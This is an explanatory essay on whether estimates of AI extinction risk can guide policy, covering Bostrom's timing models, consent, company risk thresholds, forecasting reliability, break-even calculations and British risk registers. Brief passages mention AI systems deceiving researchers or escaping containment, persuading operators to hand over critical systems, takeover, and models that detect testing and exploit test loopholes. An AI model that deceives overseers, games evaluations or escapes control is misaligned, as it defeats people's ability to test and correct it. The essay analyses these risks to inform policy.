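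However, the model overstates the harm of waiting. In the model, 2.5% of people die every year, starting immediately, which gives them 40 more years on average. The real death rate is only about 0.8% a year (170,000 deaths a day), because most people alive today won't die for decades. If the model used the real death rate, with some allowance for ageing, and the risk fell by 10% a year, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk reached roughly 7% rather than 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait would then be about ten years instead of eight months.

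Bostrom adds other factors, such as people caring less about the distant future, life being better after the launch, and extra years of life being worth progressively less. In later models he also assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of those models, the best course is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. This depends on researchers being able to contain the system and test it reliably during the pause. If it could deceive them or escape, the danger would begin when they built it, and a pause after that might be too late.

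All of these results count only people alive now. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds this especially surprising because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the huge number of people who might live in the future. Counting future people means that a delay can save lives overall with a much smaller reduction in extinction risk. A year's delay results in at most about 62 million deaths. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it causes. If extinction would also prevent a quadrillion future lives, lowering the risk by 1 in 10 million would be enough.

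Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the wider question for future work. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse this standpoint all things considered, but that its implications were worth exploring. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström replies that policymakers may use the conclusion without the restriction, and that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. Bostrom's working paper calls it "clear" that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the forum version calls it only "plausible".

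### Who may take the risk?

The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides for themselves, and if the operation fails, nobody else dies. With superintelligence, a few companies would decide for everyone, including people who have much less to gain. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people should. Jones similarly finds that people on low incomes should accept more risk for growth. So people who agreed on the probability of extinction could still reasonably disagree about whether to accept it.

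*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing the passenger, two close relatives and the driver. Any sane passenger would refuse. But the jump would be a terrible idea even if consent didn't matter, because at $10 million a life, the risk to the three passengers alone is an expected loss of $300,000. Surgery is a better test of whether consent matters, because it can be worth the risk on average and still need the patient's permission.

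In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for informed consent to superintelligence from a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require everyone to agree, because that would amount to a ban. Majority consent would at least take the decision away from a few executives, but it would still let a majority risk the lives of a minority, and of children who can't vote. It is also hard to see how consent could be informed when experts' estimates of the risk run from less than 0.01% to more than 99%.

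Nobody has held such a vote, and the available surveys are a poor substitute. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reports in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that two-thirds of American adults think advanced AI is likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

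Giving an issue low priority is different from consenting to the risk. Some of these voters may think that politicians can't do anything about AI, or may not have meant "likely" very seriously. Both surveys measure what people expect or worry about, not the largest chance of extinction they would accept. Häggström guesses that the average person, offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for a chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would reject even a 1% chance, let alone 95%, and think the question mad. He may be right, but he has no survey to support this. A survey would also need to allow for how much people's answers about small probabilities depend on the form of the question.

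### Proposals to set a limit for AI

At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks from their AI would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by what an AI system can do or by how much risk it creates. Koessler and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommend using both. A company or regulator would first choose a risk threshold, such as a maximum increase in the probability of a given number of deaths. Analysts would then model how AI could cause those deaths and identify the abilities that would push the risk over the threshold. An AI system with those abilities would need extra safety measures before the company could go ahead.

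Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely mainly on the ability thresholds, because companies can test what a system does more reliably than they can estimate the risk it creates. They would use the risk threshold to justify where the ability thresholds are set. That would make it harder for a company to wait until it has built a profitable product before deciding how much risk is acceptable. But if the model of how AI causes harm is wrong, the ability thresholds will be wrong too, even when the tests are accurate.

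A numerical limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, bring in outside assessors, and have different assessors estimate different steps so that no single assessor controls the result. They think regulators should ultimately choose the limit, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide what risks society should bear.

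Someone would also have to divide the limit between developers. American rocket launch regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, but later replaced these with a single limit of about 100 in a million for all three combined. AI has no agreed total limit to divide. If each company counts only the risk it adds to what its competitors would do anyway, every company can stay within its limit while the total risk keeps growing. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might behave recklessly in part because they expect their competitors to do so.

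Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to start by calculating the probability that they will lose control of superintelligence. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, he and three students named this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist who supposedly set a limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark's own calculation gives 90%. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a method and published their results, the numbers would create political pressure for safety rules.

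The proposal would make companies show their reasoning, which most of them don't do now. But the Compton constant is only an estimate, so someone would still have to decide how high a value is acceptable. It also measures the risk of losing control, which includes outcomes that people survive.

As of December 2025, no leading company had adopted a limit of this kind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the safety policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None stated both how severe and how probable a harm would have to be for the company to consider it unacceptable. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or badly injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set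 its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, also without a probability, and had no threshold for loss of control. Google DeepMind declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from misaligned AI because its work on the subject was still exploratory.

Some policies also take competitors' actions into account. Stelling and colleagues quote Anthropic's, under which the company might relax its required safeguards if another developer had already built equally dangerous AI without them, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI had a similar clause. Koessler and colleagues had warned about this kind of reasoning the year before.

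Two sets of laws now refer to such policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a policy that meets certain criteria. Stelling and colleagues describe both systems as holding companies to policies the companies write themselves. Britain's guideline for chemical plants specifies both a number of deaths and a frequency, whereas the AI policies specify at most a number of deaths.

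## Can these estimates guide policy?

A government that restricts AI because of a 10% chance of extinction has to justify that figure to the people it restricts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did, think no government could. They argued this in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and republished the essay in October 2026 because they thought the estimates then driving public debate were no more rigorous. They want people to ask for the evidence behind estimates of AI risk, as everyone would if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years.

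Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics forecasting extinction, or to companies using the forecasts privately. But they argue that a democratic state, unlike someone offering odds on a horse race, owes people an explanation, because it shouldn't limit their freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly would certainly burden particular people and companies in order to prevent a speculative harm.

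### Past cases, theory and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, which is good enough for setting prices. Political events are harder to forecast this way, since a Greek exit from the euro could be classed with failed negotiations, broken treaties or forced changes of currency. Extinction by AI is harder still, because they think extinct mammals and past industrial revolutions provide no evidence about the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

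The second way is to calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates can't be used to predict whether people would keep control of it.

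The only remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave answers between 0.25% and 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found no special knowledge that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Some participants imagined an AI that persuades its operators to hand over critical systems, or one that accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

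A forecaster's record can sometimes substitute for reasons, but a perfect record on elections would not make people believe a forecast about aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a record hardly reveals whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, by at most one percentage point. Showing that the first is better would take roughly 100 million questions under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

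This overstates the difficulty, because the test mixes a few rare events with many ordinary ones. Suppose the second forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, each with a true probability of one in a million. If 1% were right, the chance that none of them happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Almost certainly none would happen, so 300 such questions would give fair evidence that the forecaster exaggerates. Researchers could test forecasters this way on rare accidents. But skill with rare accidents may not carry over to superintelligence, so the problem with the aliens would remain.

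### Every policy is a bet

Grace replies that governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to rush or regulate a technology already assumes something about the size of its benefits and harms. She thinks that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to decide. The surveys also disproved a common belief that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

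Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on uncertain judgments about the risk. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable. They also write that Lina Khan's estimate of 15% is about a thousand times too high for someone who calls herself an optimist, which implies a threshold for optimism of about 0.015%.

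Their better defence is that the side that wants to use state power has a heavier burden of proof. This is persuasive when the proposal is a ban on open models. It is less so if, as Russell says, leaving companies alone exposes everyone to a serious risk without their consent, because inaction then also imposes a risk on people who could reasonably object.

A government needs weaker evidence for the many measures that restrict nobody. Grace says the survey results are often a better reason for urgent further analysis than for acting on the exact numbers. A government could fund research, test AI systems and plan for emergencies based on a rough judgement, and decide about bans when it knows more. This order makes sense if the danger grows slowly enough for the research to finish first, which someone who expects superintelligence within three years may doubt.

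Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They want governments to respond faster to new evidence and to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk from AI is negligible. The last condition is too strict, because it would also rule out insuring a house. Insurance is a waste of money if the risk of fire is negligible, but people buy it because they aren't sure the risk is that low.

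The follow-up essay *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* accepts multiplying probabilities by losses for pandemics. It cites a 2019 report that warned a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations on pandemic preparedness since 2009, but governments never carried out most of them, even though they rested on much better evidence than any estimate of extinction by AI. So even a far more reliable P(doom) might not change what governments do.

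### The break-even probability

Another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that precision matters little because the right decision is the same across a wide range of estimates. One of Hanania's readers, for example, thinks that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. A short calculation can test this. If a measure costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of a loss L, it is worth taking when the probability p of that loss satisfies

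p > C/(rL).

Suppose extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. This figure counts only the eight billion people alive today, at $1 million each. That value is set at a tenth of the one American regulators use because most people live in poorer countries. Suppose also that each measure in the table removes a tenth of the risk over the next ten years. The cost of the first measure comes from the upper estimate for pandemic preparation, and the other two costs are illustrative.

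| Measure | Cost over ten years | Break-even probability | Worth it at 0.1%? | At 2%? | At 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and preparation at $2 per person per year | $160 billion | 0.02% | yes | yes | yes |
| Restrictions that cost about 1% of world output | $10 trillion | 1.25% | no | yes | yes |
| Restrictions that cost about 10% of world output | $100 trillion | 12.5% | no | no | yes |

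The reply holds for the cheap measure, which someone who believes 0.1% and someone who believes 20% can both support without settling their disagreement. But it fails for the expensive measures, which people argue about most. For Hanania's reader, 2% and 17% would lead to the same decision on the first two rows and opposite decisions on the third.

The table also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that even a 1% risk of a catastrophe that kills billions would, if taken seriously, imply drastic policies such as stopping AI development. At the table's values, cutting a 1% risk of extinction by a tenth is worth $8 trillion, less than even the milder restrictions would cost. The table would support their warning better if each life were valued at $10 million, which would make every break-even probability ten times lower, or if the loss included future generations, which would bring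 those probabilities close to zero.

### When nobody knows whether a measure would work

The calculation assumed that each measure removes a tenth of the risk, and no one has good evidence for that figure either. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a measure's cost. The $10 trillion restrictions would have to remove at least 6.25% of the risk if the probability of extinction is 2%, but only about 0.6% if it is 20%. If the probability is 0.1%, they wouldn't be worth their cost even if they removed the risk completely.

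A government that is unsure about r can use its average, as long as r doesn't depend on how large the risk is. That average must include the chance that the measure raises the risk, perhaps by moving the work to less careful developers. Suppose restrictions have a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 20% and a 40% chance of raising it by 25%. On average they cut it by 2%, which is too little to justify a cost of $10 trillion if the probability of extinction is 2%, but enough if it is 20%. If restrictions raised the risk on average, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, no probability of extinction could justify them, and they would do more harm the higher that probability was. Two people who agree on a P(doom) of 20% can therefore disagree about whether to restrict AI, because they expect restrictions to have different effects.

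r probably depends on the size of the risk. Suppose that aligning AI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk is 1% and a measure halves it. If it is hard, the risk is 40% and the same measure removes only a fiftieth of it. The measure then lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points in the easy case and 0.8 in the hard one, or 0.65 on average. Multiplying the average risk (20.5%) by the average r (26%) would instead give a reduction of 5.3 points. The correct reduction is worth $52 trillion rather than about $430 trillion, so the most expensive measure in the table would no longer be worth its price.

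The formula also needs the probability of extinction without the measure, which most published estimates don't give. As another of Hanania's readers points out, some forecasters may give low numbers because they expect governments to regulate AI. Using those numbers to argue against regulation would be circular. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers compares this with asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop looking for them. For AI, doing nothing is also hard to define, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

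Probabilities can still be useful here, because forecasters can estimate the risk twice, once with a measure and once without it. Christiano, for example, puts the probability of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, and at about 50% without efforts to prevent it. By that estimate, those efforts together remove about 70% of the risk. This estimate of r is still a guess, but a government deciding on a particular measure needs one at least as much as it needs a P(doom).

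### Eight million expected lives

Gowers calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives in expectation, and he offers this as a reason for mathematicians to work on AI safety if they can achieve such a cut. At $1 million a life, the cut would be worth $8 trillion, vastly more than the mathematicians would cost. Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research for AI safety in 2026, immediately after winning a Fields Medal, and has founded an institute to work on it.

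The 0.1% has to mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the expected saving would be about 800,000 lives. A cut of 0.1 points would remove a hundredth of the risk on Hubinger's estimate of 10%, but more than a quarter on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. It would be impossible on Fodor's estimate, because the total risk is only 0.05%.

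Gowers's argument is also conditional, and nobody has shown that mathematicians can reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The argument holds even if success is unlikely, because a one in a thousand chance would still be worth 8,000 expected lives. But anybody can claim that their project would reduce the risk by 0.1 points, and a hundred such projects would together eliminate a 10% risk. The calculation shows that a small reduction would be valuable, but it doesn't help anyone choose between projects. Tsimerman expects that an international treaty to slow AI down would do far more for safety, especially in the short term.

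### Harms that people can count

Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasters also predict losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and people will be able to check those predictions within a few years. He thinks such losses might reveal something about the larger risks. They would at least show which forecasters understand how AI causes harm, and a government could decide in advance how to respond if the losses pass a certain level.

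The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that a trend would probably imply a very low risk of extinction because it would describe present systems, not the future ones that people fear. The available counts are also poor. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, cites a public database of more than 1,600 AI incidents, but most entries are cases that were already public and that someone chose to submit. Such counts are useful for policy on fraud or self-driving cars, but a low count is no evidence against the possibility of a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over.

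Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Changing the numbers in reporting makes this worse, as when Chen's headline and Shendruk's article both moved Hubinger's deadline six years earlier, to 2030.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, but a question that is easy to settle may not matter much. When they wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined this as performance on graduate exams, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought was a poor guide even to jobs. Harford gives a similar example of a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast would not have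 helped them, because they did not ask whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles.

Public fear is no better a guide to how much a government should spend. Hammitt told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. If so, voters may demand too much protection from AI and too little from older dangers, which would fit the neglect of pandemics. But unfamiliarity can also be a sound reason for caution. If even the people who build AI have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, the public's fear is partly justified.

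Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the same reporters that he would worry far more about an escaped virus than an escaped AI. A government can sometimes address both risks at once. Better vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks would help against both a natural virus and one designed with AI.

### What governments write down

Britain's National Risk Register compares very different dangers by scoring each from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026), likelihood is measured over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for attacks. The lowest likelihood score means a chance below 0.2%, and the highest means a chance above 25%. A pandemic gets the top score for impact and a likelihood of 5–25%.

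The Cabinet Office's *Civil nuclear accident*, an entry from an earlier edition, also gives the top score for impact but calls an accident very unlikely. The Record reported the likelihood as below 0.2%, which is less than 1 in 2,500 a year if spread evenly over five years. That range has no lower limit, so it covers both a risk of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in a billion.

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI can be converted to the same five-year period by spreading the risk evenly over the years they cover, though the register does not include this conversion.

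| Estimate of extinction by AI | Chance in five years | Likelihood band |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, more than 10% in ten years | more than 5.1% | 5–25% or higher, like a pandemic |
| Tournament's AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 0.195% | below 0.2%, like a nuclear accident |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.02% | below 0.2%, like a nuclear accident |

The bands are wide enough that the experts' and superforecasters' estimates fall in the same one despite differing eightfold, which suits estimates this rough. Hubinger's figure would still move AI up by at least three bands. The impact scale suits extinction less well because its top score, 5, is also the score the guide gives to a failure of the water supply. The register also leaves out highly unlikely extremes and is used to plan for the worst *plausible* version of each danger.

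The register deals with AI differently because the guide classes it as a chronic risk, a gradual problem like climate change, and the government assesses chronic risks by another method. The guide describes several new entries for 2026, including failures of digital systems and attacks on data infrastructure, but none for loss of control over AI. The AI entry in the UK government's separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers biased decisions, disinformation, lost jobs, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, but it gives no likelihood and doesn't mention loss of control. Calling AI chronic makes sense for jobs and disinformation, but a sudden takeover would be an acute emergency.

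In February 2026 the member of parliament Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include loss of control. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the science and technology department keeps its own register of AI risks, which includes such scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not say how likely the department thinks they are. So the British government plans for loss of control, but it hasn't placed it on the public scale where people could compare it with a reactor accident.

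British officials have described the danger in words rather than numbers. In a 2023 review, the UK government said there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, but that many experts considered one "highly unlikely". The head of MI5, the domestic security service, has since warned of possible future risks from autonomous AI that evades human control, according to the House of Lords Library. "Highly unlikely" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one than a percentage. One reader might take it to mean 5% and another 1 in a million, and they would disagree about the second row of the break-even table.

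Officials can also plan without estimating a probability. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives policymakers five possible futures to consider. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that these range from slow progress with little disruption to a take-off that brings strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". A policy that works in all five scenarios is safe to adopt however likely each one is. But if a policy helps in one scenario and does harm in the other four, officials still have to judge how likely that one is.

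The 2026 International AI Safety Report treats loss of control as a hypothesised risk, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The summary in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* labels the risk "uncertain" and gives no percentage. It describes current systems as not yet capable of causing loss of control but improving in relevant areas.

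This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since people can test abilities and governments can respond to the results. But according to the same summary, AI models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and some find loopholes in the tests. A government that waits for clear evidence of dangerous abilities could therefore get it too late.
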